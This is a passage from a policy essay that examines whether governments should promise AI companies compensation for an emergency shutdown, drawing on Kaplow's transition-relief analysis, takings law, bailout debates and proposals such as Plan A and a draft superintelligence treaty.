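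Farmers and homeowners are closer to Kaplow's model because they cannot change the weather. Studies of these groups provide fairly good evidence that people who expect aid buy less insurance, and some evidence that they take less care. They provide much less evidence about how much people build. Researchers did not test a fixed payment in any of these cases, which in theory would not cause overbuilding.

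None of the studies here directly measures how much extra capacity firms build because a government has promised to pay them if it bans that capacity. Researchers would need to compare what similar firms built when all faced the same chance of a ban, only some had been promised payment, and no one yet knew whether the ban would come. The lignite case had both a threatened closure and an offer of payment, but the plants already existed. Until someone makes such a comparison, any estimate of how much a promise would add to AI construction has to come from a model and will depend heavily on the assumed probability of a shutdown.

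## Does compensation make a withdrawal politically possible?

When the British Parliament abolished slavery in many of its colonies in 1833, it paid the slave owners £20 million, which was almost 40 percent of the government's budget according to *How to take the sting out of policy transitions* (Trebilcock, 2015). The enslaved people received nothing, and Parliament immediately freed only children under six. The rest became "apprentices", who had to wait until 1838 or 1840 for their freedom. William Wilberforce and many other abolitionists accepted these terms because plantation owners were strong in the House of Lords, which might otherwise have rejected the law.

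The main political argument for compensation is that it can remove opposition from owners who could otherwise block a reform. This argument applies whether or not the owners deserve the money or could have insured themselves. If AI companies could prevent or delay a necessary shutdown, a promise that removed their opposition might be worth some overbuilding.

### How a few losers can block a reform

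In *Achieving Deregulation* (1978), Tullock points out that people who expect a reform to hurt them will oppose it strongly unless they are compensated. Deregulating trucking, for example, would hurt some truckers and help a far larger number of consumers, but each consumer has little at stake.

Canada's dairy policy shows how large the difference can be. The government sets minimum prices and limits how much farmers can produce. Trebilcock estimated in 2015 that this cost a family of four about $420 a year, too little to make most families campaign against it. But the average farmer held production quotas worth almost $2 million and could lose most of that if the government opened the market.

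Many of these owners earn only normal profits. *Transitional gains and rent extraction* (Holcombe, 2019) describes what Tullock called the transitional gains trap. Once a privilege exists, the price of the asset that carries it rises to reflect the extra income. Later buyers pay that higher price, so they earn only a normal return but lose heavily if the government ends the privilege. Kaplow's examples are taxi owners and broadcasters who paid high prices for licences that someone else first obtained. They may strongly resist deregulation, and Kaplow accepts that compensation could reduce or eliminate their resistance.

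Masur and Nash attribute a similar view to the legal scholar Saul Levmore, who in 1999 described transition relief as a way to compensate powerful interests that would otherwise oppose a new law. If the law's benefits exceed its costs, the winners can in principle compensate the losers in full and still be better off.

Such a payment can make political sense even when fairness doesn't require it. The Cato Institute's *Should Taxi Medallion Owners Be Compensated* recalls a calculation of what investors had paid for medallions, the permits to operate a taxi. The price already reflected the risk of deregulation, so buying a medallion was a fair gamble, and the owners had no claim in fairness to compensation. But an owner who knowingly took that gamble still has strong reason to lobby against deregulation, just as an AI company whose investors knew about the risk of a shutdown has strong reason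 to lobby against one.

Germany's switch from a lignite levy to paid closures also seems to support the political argument, but the closures would have cost RWE far less than the levy even without the payments, and the industry may have accepted them partly for that reason.

In *The political economy of policy transitions*, Trebilcock argues that leaders can often succeed at reform if they soften the losses and appeal to voters' values as well as their interests. His position falls between those of economists who expect politicians to abandon a policy once studies show it is wasteful and economists who think interest groups control politicians and regulators so firmly that reform is nearly hopeless. He notes that from the 1980s many countries deregulated industries and greatly expanded environmental and safety rules, often against the opposition of concentrated interests. This is encouraging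 for reformers, but it also suggests that they do not always need to compensate the people who lose from reform.

### Why payment may not end the resistance

Governments rarely pay losers in cash, as Hartle and Trebilcock (1982) observe in *Regulatory Reform and the Political Process*, though we would expect them to do so often if compensation is good politics. Hartle and Trebilcock argue that almost everyone involved has a reason to avoid it.

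A government might offer textile workers a lump sum in return for accepting lower tariffs. Each worker then has to guess how long it will take to find another job, what their house will sell for after the local factory closes, and whether politicians will keep their promise to bring in new industry. Unless the offer is very generous, workers may think they are better off fighting the change. The government could instead promise to cover actual losses, but then workers would have less reason to look for a job or to get a good price for their houses.

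Politicians prefer policies with visible benefits and hidden costs. Cash compensation makes the cost of a reform very visible without making its benefits any clearer, and it can look like an admission that the old policy was a mistake. Taxpayers may object to paying, and officials seldom want to close a programme they run. Hartle and Trebilcock find that governments therefore usually soften losses in less obvious ways, such as retraining, regional grants, delays and exemptions.

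AI companies would have doubts like the textile worker's. A company might expect to lose its lead over foreign rivals during a shutdown, and a payment based on the value of its data centres would not restore that lead. It might also doubt that a government would pay promptly during an emergency.

A US programme that began in 1962 was supposed to compensate workers who lost their jobs because of lower trade barriers. Goldfarb, in *Compensating Victims*, thinks unions probably fought less hard for trade restrictions because they expected this money. But the commission that judged the claims applied such strict criteria that it approved no payments for seven years, which infuriated the unions. The promise probably won some consent, but it reduced trust in later promises.

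Compensation can also miss people who have reason to object. Doran (2007), in *Legislative Compromise and Tax Transition Policy*, points out that discussions of transition relief often ignore indirect losses. If Congress ended the tax exemption for municipal bonds but kept it for existing ones, bondholders would lose nothing, but local governments would pay more to borrow and specialist bond traders would lose business. In an AI shutdown, compensating the developers would still leave chip makers, electricity suppliers and customers with reasons to resist.

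Including these groups would make the promise more expensive, and it might be hard to know where to stop. Goldfarb quotes Robert Harris of the Urban Institute, a research organisation, on a US programme for coal miners whose work had damaged their lungs. The programme ended up paying many people without such damage. Most of those involved knew this would happen, but the pressure to pay was "politically irresistible".

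### Payment can buy consent to bad reforms

Kaplow asks why we should assume that compensation will remove opposition to good reforms rather than bad ones. He sees some basis for optimism, because if the supporters of a reform had to compensate every loser in full, they would go ahead only if its benefits exceeded its costs. But he worries that in practice governments will pay only the losers with political influence.

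Suppose a reform would bring its supporters $100 million but cost an organised industry $60 million and a scattered group of people with no lobbyists $80 million. If the supporters had to compensate everyone, they would need $140 million and would give up. If they compensate only the industry, they keep $40 million and the reform passes, although society loses $40 million overall.

Goldfarb also argues that a government that wants to be fair should pay everyone its reform hurts, while one that only wants to pass the reform should pay as little as possible to as few people as possible. One payment is therefore unlikely to serve both purposes well.

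An AI shutdown ordered by mistake could resemble the reform in this example. Hospitals and small businesses that depended on the systems might suffer but have little influence, while the companies that could fight the order would have little reason to do so if they expected full compensation. Those companies might also be best able to explain why the alarm was false. Promising compensation weakens their reason to object to a shutdown, whether or not it is justified.

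### Payment can encourage lobbying for privileges

Kaplow's other objection is that expecting compensation encourages rent seeking years before a reform. Rent seeking means spending resources to win favours from government rather than to produce anything. If an industry expects compensation when a privilege ends, the privilege is worth more, so the industry has more reason to lobby for it in the first place.

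Suppose an industry wants a tax break worth $10 million a year for ten years, and there is an even chance that Congress will repeal it after five. Ignoring interest, the tax break is worth $75 million on average if Congress pays nothing on repeal, and $100 million if it pays in full. A promise of full compensation therefore gives the industry reason to spend up to $25 million more to get the tax break. Compensation may later help Congress end the tax break, but it may also be one reason the tax break exists. Kaplow therefore doubts that buying off opponents is clearly beneficial once we count the bad policies it encourages and the money people spend pursuing them.

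This objection applies less directly to AI companies, because most of what they build does not depend on a privilege like a taxi licence. But a promise of compensation would make some government favours more valuable to them. For example, a permit for a very large data centre would be worth more if the government had to pay to close it.

Ramseyer and Nakazato (1989), in *Tax Transitions and the Protection Racket*, reach the opposite conclusion about lobbying. As Doran explains their argument, legislators can threaten to repeal a tax break and then collect campaign contributions from the people who want to keep it. In the example, the industry still has $50 million at stake after five years. Without a promise of relief, it might spend up to that amount to prevent repeal. A promise of full relief would remove its reason to spend anything, because it would lose nothing from repeal. Ramseyer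 and Nakazato recognise that legislators therefore have a reason not to promise relief.

They deny that promising compensation would increase lobbying at the start. A risk-neutral industry should be indifferent between a guaranteed tax break and a larger, unguaranteed one of equal expected value. For instance, a guaranteed tax break of $7.5 million a year is worth $75 million, the same as the original unguaranteed one.

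Kaplow replies that this argument assumes Congress would shrink the tax break by just the right amount. The theory behind the argument treats later tax laws as the product of lobbying, so it is inconsistent to assume that lobbying has no effect on the original law. Legislators who could not repeal a tax break for oil companies without compensating them could also threaten the same companies with a new tax or regulation instead.

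Kaplow is more convincing about initial lobbying, but he does not claim to know whether total lobbying would rise or fall. For AI, the saving that Ramseyer and Nakazato describe may matter more, since companies already have large investments to defend. But a promise of compensation would remove only their reason to fight a shutdown, and they could spend the same money lobbying over who qualifies and how the government values their assets.

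### How having to pay affects the government

Besides changing how hard the losers fight, compensation may affect governments directly, because they have to find the money. Kaplow compares this to an accident that both sides could help prevent. If the person who causes the accident pays for all the harm, the victim has no financial reason to be careful. If that person pays nothing, only the victim has such a reason. Similarly, full compensation removes the owner's incentive to avoid losses, while no compensation leaves the government with no financial incentive to avoid causing them.

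The usual argument for making governments pay compensation is that they otherwise ignore costs outside their own budgets, a problem called fiscal illusion, and so act too readily. Kaplow finds this argument incomplete because most of the benefits of government action fall outside the budget too. A government that ignored both might act too much or too little. If it had to pay all the costs while the public received all the benefits, it would probably act too rarely. This is a particular concern for a shutdown, since preventing a disaster brings in no revenue to cover the compensation.

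Compensation may also lead a government to act more often than it would if it paid nothing. A small group with a lot to lose often organises better than a large group whose members each gain a little, so without compensation politicians may give the small group's losses too much weight. Compensation spreads the cost among taxpayers, who are less likely to organise.

The effect on an agency is equally uncertain. If officials gain power and prestige from larger budgets, a duty to pay compensation could tempt them to do more. But large compensation costs might attract unwelcome attention and make it harder for the agency to compete for funds. Some agencies may be too eager to act, and having to pay could usefully restrain them, but others may already be too passive.

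There is little evidence on this question. Kaplow cites a 1979 study by the economists Cordes and Weisbrod, who found that federal highway money in the United States tended to shift towards states with lower compensation requirements. This suggests that governments build fewer roads when they must pay more compensation. But Kaplow notes that the political forces that might produce the opposite result seem less important for highways. AI companies may have much more power to stop a shutdown than the typical homeowner has to stop a road, so the highway study is a poor guide to how promising compensation would affect the chance of a shutdown.

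In *The Hidden Function of Takings Compensation*, Bell and Parchomovsky offer a different argument for making governments pay, which is that compensation limits corruption. If an official can take a $90,000 house without paying for it, the owner might pay a bribe of almost that much to keep it. An owner who would receive $90,000 in compensation has little reason to pay a bribe. An honest official can still take the house when a road is worth more to the public.

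They add that overpaying owners is even worse for corruption than underpaying them. An owner who would receive $120,000 for the same house has a reason to bribe the official to take it, and taxpayers would supply the money. Their theory is also a reason not to replace compensation with private insurance, which they think could encourage corruption.

This argument is close to what Ramseyer and Nakazato say about tax breaks, and it has the same weakness, because a corrupt official could make some other threat. Kaplow agrees that constitutional rules on compensation can protect unpopular minorities and political opponents, but warns that a narrow rule is easy to evade and a very broad one could prevent almost any policy. For AI, the argument is strongest where an official can single out one company. It is weaker for a general shutdown, which would be a very costly way to extort money from one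 firm.

### Binding the next government

A duty to pay compensation when a policy is repealed also lets one government limit what the next can do. Kaplow points out that if ending a policy is expensive, it may survive after voters have rejected the party that introduced it. Governments can also limit their successors in a similar way through long-term contracts or durable public projects.

Some difficulty in repealing policies may be useful. If two parties reverse each other's policies whenever they win an election, everyone has to keep adapting, and companies may shift business into years with more favourable rules. A steady compromise could work better than constant changes, even if neither party likes it much. But Kaplow notes that a closely divided electorate already gives both parties reasons to be moderate. A government that knows repeal will be expensive may also design its policies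 to be hard to undo.

A government that strongly supported the AI industry could promise full compensation to make a shutdown too expensive for its successor, and any resulting overbuilding would raise the cost further. A promise of partial compensation might instead help the successor by reducing the companies' resistance. Compensation is more likely to make a shutdown possible if the main obstacle is opposition from the companies rather than the cost to the budget.

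### A promise in advance or an offer at the time

A government can buy consent without promising anything beforehand, by waiting until it wants to act and then offering whatever is necessary. Britain's Parliament did this when it paid the slave owners, as did Germany when it agreed to pay for closing lignite plants.

Compensation offered at the time of a shutdown distorts earlier investment only to the extent that investors expected it. In the basic data centre example, with an even chance of a shutdown, a company that sees a one-in-four chance of full compensation behaves as if the government had promised to cover a quarter of its loss. It builds 3.6 units, compared with 2 if it expected no compensation and 6 if it were certain of full compensation. A completely unexpected payment causes no overbuilding, but a government can't easily surprise investors repeatedly, and shareholders in German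 utilities seem to have expected payment before anyone offered it.

In *When disadvantageous changes in tax rules are introduced*, which summarises ideas from his book *When Rules Change* (2000), Shaviro favours a general rule against relief, with occasional exceptions to "grease the wheels" for a repeal. He thinks tax breaks are usually harmful. Congress tends to protect existing owners when it ends a tax break, but lets them keep their gains when it creates one, which makes tax breaks easier to expand than to remove. Shaviro thinks a general rule against relief would help correct this bias. Doran doubts that it would, because Congress would have to become more willing to impose losses than to take away gains.

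Doran himself thinks Congress may do just as well without a general rule on transition relief. Legislators pass tax laws by compromising, and relief is one of the things they can trade. If a rule always required or always prohibited relief, they would have to compromise on something else, probably by making the reform itself smaller. Either rule would therefore favour the status quo.

Offering compensation at the time of the reform can also be cheaper than promising it years earlier. The government can see who can block the reform and pay only them, whereas an earlier promise has to cover everyone who might later be able to block it.

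These advantages depend on having time to negotiate. In an emergency, an AI company that knew the government needed its cooperation within hours could demand a very high price or delay the shutdown by arguing about the terms. Promising compensation in advance would settle at least some of those terms before the company had this leverage.

Doran's argument may apply better to an earlier stage, when a legislature decides whether to give the government the power to order a shutdown. Legislators could offer compensation in return for the industry's support. But even if they meant it as a one-time bargain, it would be an advance promise to anyone who built a data centre after the law passed. They could limit the overbuilding by covering only data centres that already existed, but companies that planned to build many more would then have less reason to support the law.

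## Can a government credibly refuse to pay?

Kaplow's argument against compensation works only if companies believe that the government will not pay. Suppose the government announces today that it will never pay for an AI shutdown, and companies respond by building cautiously. If it orders a shutdown years later, it will be tempted to pay anyway. Refusing cannot shrink data centres that have already been built, while paying might save lenders from bankruptcy, protect people's pensions and reduce the companies' resistance to the order.

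A government that announces it won't compensate companies may be tempted to pay them once they have built. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, and it also affects fishing buybacks. Companies can foresee the temptation, so they may ignore the announcement and build as if they will be compensated.

Kaplow's model assumes that the government keeps its word, but he mentions two things that might make it do so. One is a formal rule, such as a constitutional requirement or a policy that the legislature imposes on an agency. The other is a strong social norm, such as the widespread view that arbitrary confiscation is illegitimate.

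It is easier to make a government pay compensation than to stop it from paying. An owner with a legal right to compensation can sue for it. But if the government pays after saying it wouldn't, the recipients have no reason to complain, and each taxpayer loses very little. Congress could pass a law forbidding payments, but it could repeal that law in the week of a shutdown.

A government could instead announce no policy and decide whether to pay when the time comes. Kaplow thinks this invites costly lobbying. It also leaves companies unsure how much protection they have, which makes that protection less useful as insurance, but the hope of payment still encourages them to build more.

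### Could the courts require payment?

In the United States, the government might have to pay even if it wanted to refuse. The Takings Clause of the Constitution prevents it from taking private property for public use without compensation. *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (Musser, 2026) considers how the clause affects laws that make AI developers disclose their secrets. The AI developer xAI has used the clause to challenge a California law that requires developers to publish general information about their training data. In March 2026, a federal court declined to block the law because xAI had not shown that the required disclosures threatened any trade secrets. The case is on appeal. A shutdown would raise different issues, but a court would probably start from the same rules.

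The clause protects only property. Data centres and chips clearly qualify, but model weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a system behaves, are a harder case. Musser explains that copyright does not cover weights, because a mathematical process produces them rather than a human author, and that patents suit only some AI inventions. Companies therefore usually rely on trade secret law. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets count as property under the clause. Companies had to give the Environmental Protection Agency confidential data to register their pesticides, and the court held that the agency could not use the data to approve competitors' products without paying for it, at least for the period when the law had promised secrecy.

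Under the total wipeout rule, a court may treat a regulation as a taking without looking any further if the regulation eliminates "all economically beneficial use" of a property. Otherwise, the court weighs three factors from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. City of New York*: how much value the owner lost, whether the regulation upset reasonable expectations behind the investment, and whether it had the character of an ordinary government seizure. Musser remarks that the last factor's meaning is often mysterious. In a shutdown, each factor could favour either side.

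| Factor | Reasons to require payment | Reasons not to |
|---|---|---|
| Lost value | A system that cannot run earns nothing | The chips may have other uses, and a temporary order allows later earnings |
| Expectations | The government encouraged the investment or promised to pay | The company warned its own investors that this might happen |
| Character | The government uses the assets itself | The assets stay with their owner and stand idle |

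The second factor resembles the reliance argument that Graetz and Kaplow rejected as circular, because what companies can reasonably expect depends partly on what the government has told them. A promise of compensation could therefore create a legal claim. The government could instead try to license advanced systems on the condition that it will pay nothing for a shutdown. Musser discusses a similar condition for disclosure and finds scholars divided. Some argue that the government cannot constitutionally make a company give up property rights to get a licence.

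Courts have not settled whether an order that leaves chips and weights idle, without seizing them, would be a taking. One question is whether the total wipeout rule applies to anything except land. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly*, a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that forced tobacco companies to disclose their formulas. One judge in the majority called this a total wipeout, because a trade secret loses all legal protection once it is public. The other thought the rule covered only land, but that the law failed the *Penn Central* test anyway. A shutdown differs from forced disclosure because the weights would stay secret but the company could not use them.

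The answer may also depend on what the court counts as the property. A permanent shutdown could eliminate all the value of the weights, but only part of the value of a data centre whose chips have other uses. A temporary order is harder to call a total loss of value, although the weights may be obsolete by the time it ends.

Even if a shutdown is a taking, the government may not owe anything. Musser notes that takings in response to emergencies can go uncompensated, and that states have traditionally had more freedom to regulate property to protect public health. Both exceptions might cover a dangerous AI system, but only a court case would settle whether they do. The emergency argument might weaken if the order lasted for years, and the public health exception concerns states, while a national shutdown would come from the federal government. If the government took over the chips or weights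 for its own use, the companies would have a stronger claim to compensation, unless the emergency exception applied.

A law is also more vulnerable in court if it has no procedure for claiming compensation. In *Philip Morris*, the court struck down the whole statute because it gave the companies no way to claim. In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court accepted a system that required companies to go through arbitration before suing. Musser therefore advises regulators to provide a claims procedure. In a shutdown, this could help prevent a dispute over compensation from delaying the order.

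Even an uncertain legal claim can affect investment. In the data centre example, a 30 percent chance that a court will award full compensation leads the company to build 3.85 units instead of 2.

### The dispute over a federal backstop

In November 2025, Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, told a business conference that the US government could help attract investment in AI infrastructure by guaranteeing loans, according to The Standard's *OpenAI boss calls on governments to build AI infrastructure*. CIOL's *Let the market decide* (2025) puts OpenAI's own infrastructure commitment at $1.4 trillion. After fierce criticism, Friar said that OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop and that using the word "muddies the point" (Dataconomy, 2025).

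The next day David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, wrote, "There will be no federal bailout for AI." He reasoned that the country had at least five companies building the most advanced models, so if one failed, others would take its place. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, denied wanting government guarantees for its data centres and wrote that taxpayers should not rescue companies that "make bad business decisions or otherwise lose in the market" (Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025)). He added, "If we screw up and can't fix it, we should fail" (techpartner.news' *OpenAI does not 'want government guarantees' for massive AI data center buildout*).

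But Altman has also given investors a reason to doubt such refusals. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's Sam Altman is not looking for government rescue* (2025) quotes him as saying that when something gets "sufficiently huge", the federal government is "kind of the insurer of the last resort". He can consistently oppose a rescue and still expect one. OpenAI did want other kinds of help. Altman said it had discussed loan guarantees for chip factories, and Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman distances OpenAI from data center bailout talk* (2025) describes a policy document in which the company proposed that data centres qualify for federal manufacturing incentives.

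Sacks and Altman were talking about companies that fail in the market. Sacks's reasoning would not apply to a general shutdown, because all five companies would have to stop at the same time and none could take over from the others.

During 2026, the government became more interested in owning part of the AI industry. In June, President Trump said of making the public a partner in AI companies, "It would be a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). His government had already taken stakes in Intel and IBM. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the public to have a 50% stake in AI companies, but Stan (2026) pointed out in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* that no legal mechanism existed. In July, Deutscher (2026) reported in *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* that OpenAI might give the government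 some of its shares.

A public stake in an AI company would make it harder for the government to refuse compensation. A government that owned 5 percent of OpenAI would lose five cents for every dollar that a shutdown took off the company's value, and officials would have to explain the loss. If citizens held the shares directly, many voters would have a personal interest in compensation.

Bailouts also face opposition from both left and right. Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *An AI Bailout Will Be a ‘Which Side Are You On’ Moment*, urge Democrats to reject any lifeline for the industry. Kyrylenko (2026), in *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes*, objects that government stakes would concentrate more power in Washington. The People United, a political action committee, wants members of Congress to pledge publicly not to bail out AI companies, according to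 its campaign letter *No Bailouts for the AI Billionaires*. Such pressure makes a refusal more believable, because politicians who pay may lose votes. But a politician who had pledged not to rescue failing companies could still vote to pay companies that the government itself had closed.

### A crash is different from a shutdown

In a market crash, AI companies lose money because customers or investors do not want what they have built, whereas in a shutdown the government causes the loss. A rescue after a crash is meant to keep companies or their lenders in business, but compensation for a shutdown goes to companies that the government has just told to stop.

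The main proposals against bailouts deal with crashes. *After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali 2026), a Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator paper, argues that Congress should not bail out AI companies, related technology companies or the financial firms that lose money on them. If the government does give relief, Ramzanali wants the public to get something in return, such as shares. He also proposes turning abandoned data centres into a public cloud computing service and expanding unemployment insurance. Preparing help for workers could make a refusal more credible, because a government that can support them directly has less reason to rescue their employers.

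These ideas would need changes to work in a shutdown. Shares are a good return for the public if a company recovers from a crash, but they may be worth little if the company can never run its main systems again. A public cloud could use the idle chips for other kinds of computing, but not for the systems that had alarmed the government.

AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* argues that the US government has already begun a bailout. Its examples include direct investments, tax credits for data centres, and a $1 billion loan to restart the Three Mile Island nuclear plant to power Microsoft's data centres. But the institute defines a bailout as support to prevent a collapse, and most of these measures seem intended to speed up a growing industry. They are better evidence of how much the government wants the industry to succeed than of a bailout, and that desire may lead investors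 to expect a rescue.

A shutdown could also cause a crash. Ramzanali reports that five large technology companies expected to spend about $700 billion on capital investment in 2026, and that much of the private credit behind AI infrastructure comes from retirement accounts, life insurers and pension funds. The government might refuse to pay the AI companies and still rescue their lenders. If lenders expect this, they will charge too little interest on loans for risky data centres, so companies will build too many even if their shareholders expect no compensation.

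Some of this protection may not require a new decision by Congress. Dayen (2026) points out in *The AI Bailout Could Be Baked Into the AI Bubble* that private equity firms with large holdings of AI-related assets often own life insurers too. If one of those insurers fails, state guaranty funds pay its policyholders.

Private companies can also provide guarantees. *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the chipmaker was considering a $250 billion guarantee for an OpenAI data centre campus in Ohio. A private guarantor bears its own losses, so it should be more careful than a government. But Nvidia profits from selling chips for the data centres, and a shutdown would hurt its sales just as lenders called on the guarantee. Its shareholders might then ask the government for help too.

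*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) treats the expectation of rescue in AI as a form of charity hazard. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, argues that governments cannot credibly commit to letting a critical industry fail or leaving disaster victims without help, and that they often don't charge for this protection. For AI, the hazard depends on whether a catastrophe would be serious enough to force an emergency response and whether the government thinks the industry is too important to the economy or national security to lose. Trout considers the first condition met until experts can rule out more of the dangers they warn about, and thinks the second is becoming more likely.

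Even if a government doesn't rescue a bankrupt company, it could still provide relief through emergency services, help for victims, or cheap loans and contracts that allow the industry to recover faster. Trout's brief look at the 2010 *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill suggests that such relief was quite limited in that case, although the companies responsible still relied on the government's emergency response.

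If the government cannot avoid being the insurer of last resort, it could at least charge for that insurance. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes that developers pay a fee for each large training run, based on its estimated risk. The programme would cover harm to other people, not the developers' own losses from a shutdown.

Trout adds that a disaster may provoke a regulatory backlash, and that a bailout is less likely when a backlash is more likely. An emergency shutdown is an extreme form of backlash. If it follows an accident that an AI company caused, voters will probably not want to compensate the company. If the government acts on a warning before anyone is harmed, the companies will seem less to blame and may be more likely to be paid. Investors may therefore expect compensation for some shutdowns and not for others.

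### Promising not to take

Governments also face the opposite temptation, to take assets they promised to leave alone. Kaplow describes a government that seizes capital once and promises never to do it again. The seizure would raise money without discouraging future investment if nobody expected it and everyone believed the promise, but people probably would not believe the promise. Investors already avoid countries where they fear expropriation, and Kaplow suspects that governments usually gain less from seizing assets than they lose from reduced investment.

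Bostrom thinks AI companies could be unusually tempting targets for expropriation because they might make enormous profits while employing few people, and the public might blame them for job losses. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom 2025) therefore proposes ways to deter expropriation. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI capable enough to transform the economy and national security. In the proposed model, companies develop AGI under government rules and sell shares to people and governments around the world. The host government pledges, ideally in laws and treaties, not to nationalise the companies, impose special punitive taxes on them or force foreign shareholders to sell.

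One argument for this is that property law is older and better tested than any new institution for governing AGI. Another is that a country has less reason to race against or sabotage another country's AGI company if it can buy a share of the company and trusts that it will keep that share. The country needs that trust before it invests, so Bostrom wants credible protection in advance, not just fair treatment when the time comes.

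This does not necessarily support a promise to compensate companies for a shutdown. Kaplow asks whether it is good for people to anticipate what the government will do. If they expect it to seize dangerous assets, they will acquire fewer of them, which is desirable, whereas if they expect it to seize all capital, they will produce less of everything. A government can therefore consistently promise never to nationalise AI companies while refusing to pay them for a shutdown. Under Bostrom's model, the government could also block unsafe products and halt the development of more advanced AI models until they meet safety standards.

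A genuine safety shutdown may be hard to distinguish from expropriation in practice. Bostrom warns that national security would give a government a ready excuse for interfering with a successful company. One useful sign is whether the government gains anything besides safety. If it closes a company for being dangerous and then uses the same systems itself, investors have good reason to call this expropriation.

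Some of Bostrom's protections could also make a justified shutdown harder. A company with data centres in several countries might keep some running after one government ordered it to stop. Bostrom wants influential people to own shares so that they will oppose confiscation, but they would have the same financial reason to oppose an uncompensated shutdown. Wide ownership could therefore make expropriation less likely and compensation more likely.

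*Open Global Investment Comparisons and Critique* reports an objection from Wei Dai, who writes about AI risk, that the model rewards the founders and early investors of AGI companies for raising the risk of existential catastrophe. Bostrom replied that it might be bad to punish people financially for following the incentives they faced at the time, though he would accept higher taxes if they stayed well below 100 percent. This reply is weaker as a defence of compensation for a shutdown, because leaving investors with the loss on a dangerous asset is not an extra punishment, and if they know about the policy beforehand, it is one of the incentives they face.

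### What do investors already expect?

Nobody seems to have measured how much compensation AI investors expect if there is a shutdown. They probably expect some, since companies might win in court and the government has taken a strong interest in the industry. Shareholders in German utilities also seem to have expected compensation before anyone offered it. But AI investors can't count on full compensation, given the exceptions in takings law and the opposition to bailouts.

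The harm a promise does is therefore how much more companies would build with it than without it, and it is misleading to assume that without it they would expect no compensation. The table shows this difference for a promise of full compensation in the data centre example, with an even chance of a shutdown. With the promise, the company builds 6 units.

| Share of the loss the company already expects to recover | Size without a promise | Units the promise adds | Cost to society of the added units |
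|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 25 percent | 3.6 | 2.4 | 3.36 |
| 50 percent | 4.67 | 1.33 | 2.22 |
| 75 percent | 5.43 | 0.57 | 1.06 |

If the company already expects to recover half of its loss, the promise adds only a third as many units as it would if the company expected nothing. The promise still does more than half as much harm, because the last units built are the most wasteful.

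The possibility of a rescue can cause more overbuilding than a firm promise of compensation if larger companies are more likely to be rescued. Suppose the government has promised nothing, but each unit a company builds raises its chance of full compensation by 10 percentage points, because the failure of a larger company would hurt more people. The company will then build about 8.28 units. With a firm promise it would build only 6, since it would no longer need to grow to improve its chance of compensation.

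A limited promise could also reduce building if companies believed the limit. Suppose the company in the example expects to recover half of its losses, and the government convinces it that it will recover exactly a quarter. The company will then build 3.6 units instead of 4.67. But a government that cannot credibly promise to pay nothing may also struggle to convince companies that it will pay only a quarter. If the company treats the quarter as guaranteed and still sees an even chance of recovering the rest, it will build about 5.08 units, more than it would have built without the promise.

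## Would promising AI firms compensation for a shutdown do more harm than good?

A promise of compensation could help a government stop AI companies in an emergency. It could also bring the emergency closer by helping the companies build faster. It is hard to say which effect would be larger, and plans for slowing or stopping AI contain surprisingly little about owners' losses.

### What current plans would do for owners

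The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, sets out its preferred course of action, "Plan A", in *AI 2040*. The United States and China would delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) lists the main methods as slower research, more openness from AI companies, and power spread across more companies and countries. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the plan, explains that today's companies would keep training AI and selling it to businesses, but only in monitored data centres and under a limit on capabilities that both governments would raise together. The payments it describes go to citizens, who would each receive a yearly dividend that starts at $25,000 in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035.

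Owners would still earn much less than they could without the plan. Séb Krier, a critic of the plan, calls parts of it expropriation. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the plan's supporters deny wanting to nationalise anything, but accept that their policies would "dramatically cut AI company profits". They mention in particular a rule that would make companies publish their research. Trade secrets can count as property under the US Constitution, so this rule could lead to claims for compensation even if no data centre closed.

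More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies later signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to slow AI development. The AI Futures Project responded with *How to pace the US frontier*, which sets out four options the United States could adopt on its own. The simplest is a temporary pause in which companies could use their chips only to run existing models for outside customers. A looser version would reserve 70 percent of computing power for customers and 25 percent for published safety research, leaving 5 percent for making AI more capable. A third option would restrict the use of new models in AI research, and a fourth would cap the risk that each company may create. The proposal does not mention any payment to owners.

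*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter plan, a draft treaty that would ban large training runs, possibly for decades, and put every cluster of more than 16 advanced chips under inspection. Scher and colleagues accept that this would impose costs on industry and financial markets. Their draft rules on training, chips and research do not compensate owners for those costs, although they note in the commentary that the US government could use eminent domain to gather chips into monitored sites if it paid for them.

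In an appendix, Scher and colleagues also suggest that governments could buy chips, or offer cheap electricity to owners who bring them in. They rate these offers as very useful for rounding up clusters of around 100 chips or fewer, but give the offers no role for clusters of 10,000 or more, which inspectors can find from their size, heat and power lines. Payment therefore helps most with small owners who could otherwise hide their chips, but the big AI companies have most of the money at stake.

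U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (S.4214) in March 2026. It would halt the building and upgrading of AI data centres, including work already under way, until Congress passed laws on AI safety, jobs, electricity bills and other matters. The bill provides no compensation, and it would treat owners very unevenly because existing data centres could keep running. A company with a half-finished data centre could earn nothing from the money it had spent, while a competitor that had finished a month earlier might be able to charge more because nobody could add capacity. Companies that expected the bill to pass would have good reason to finish early.

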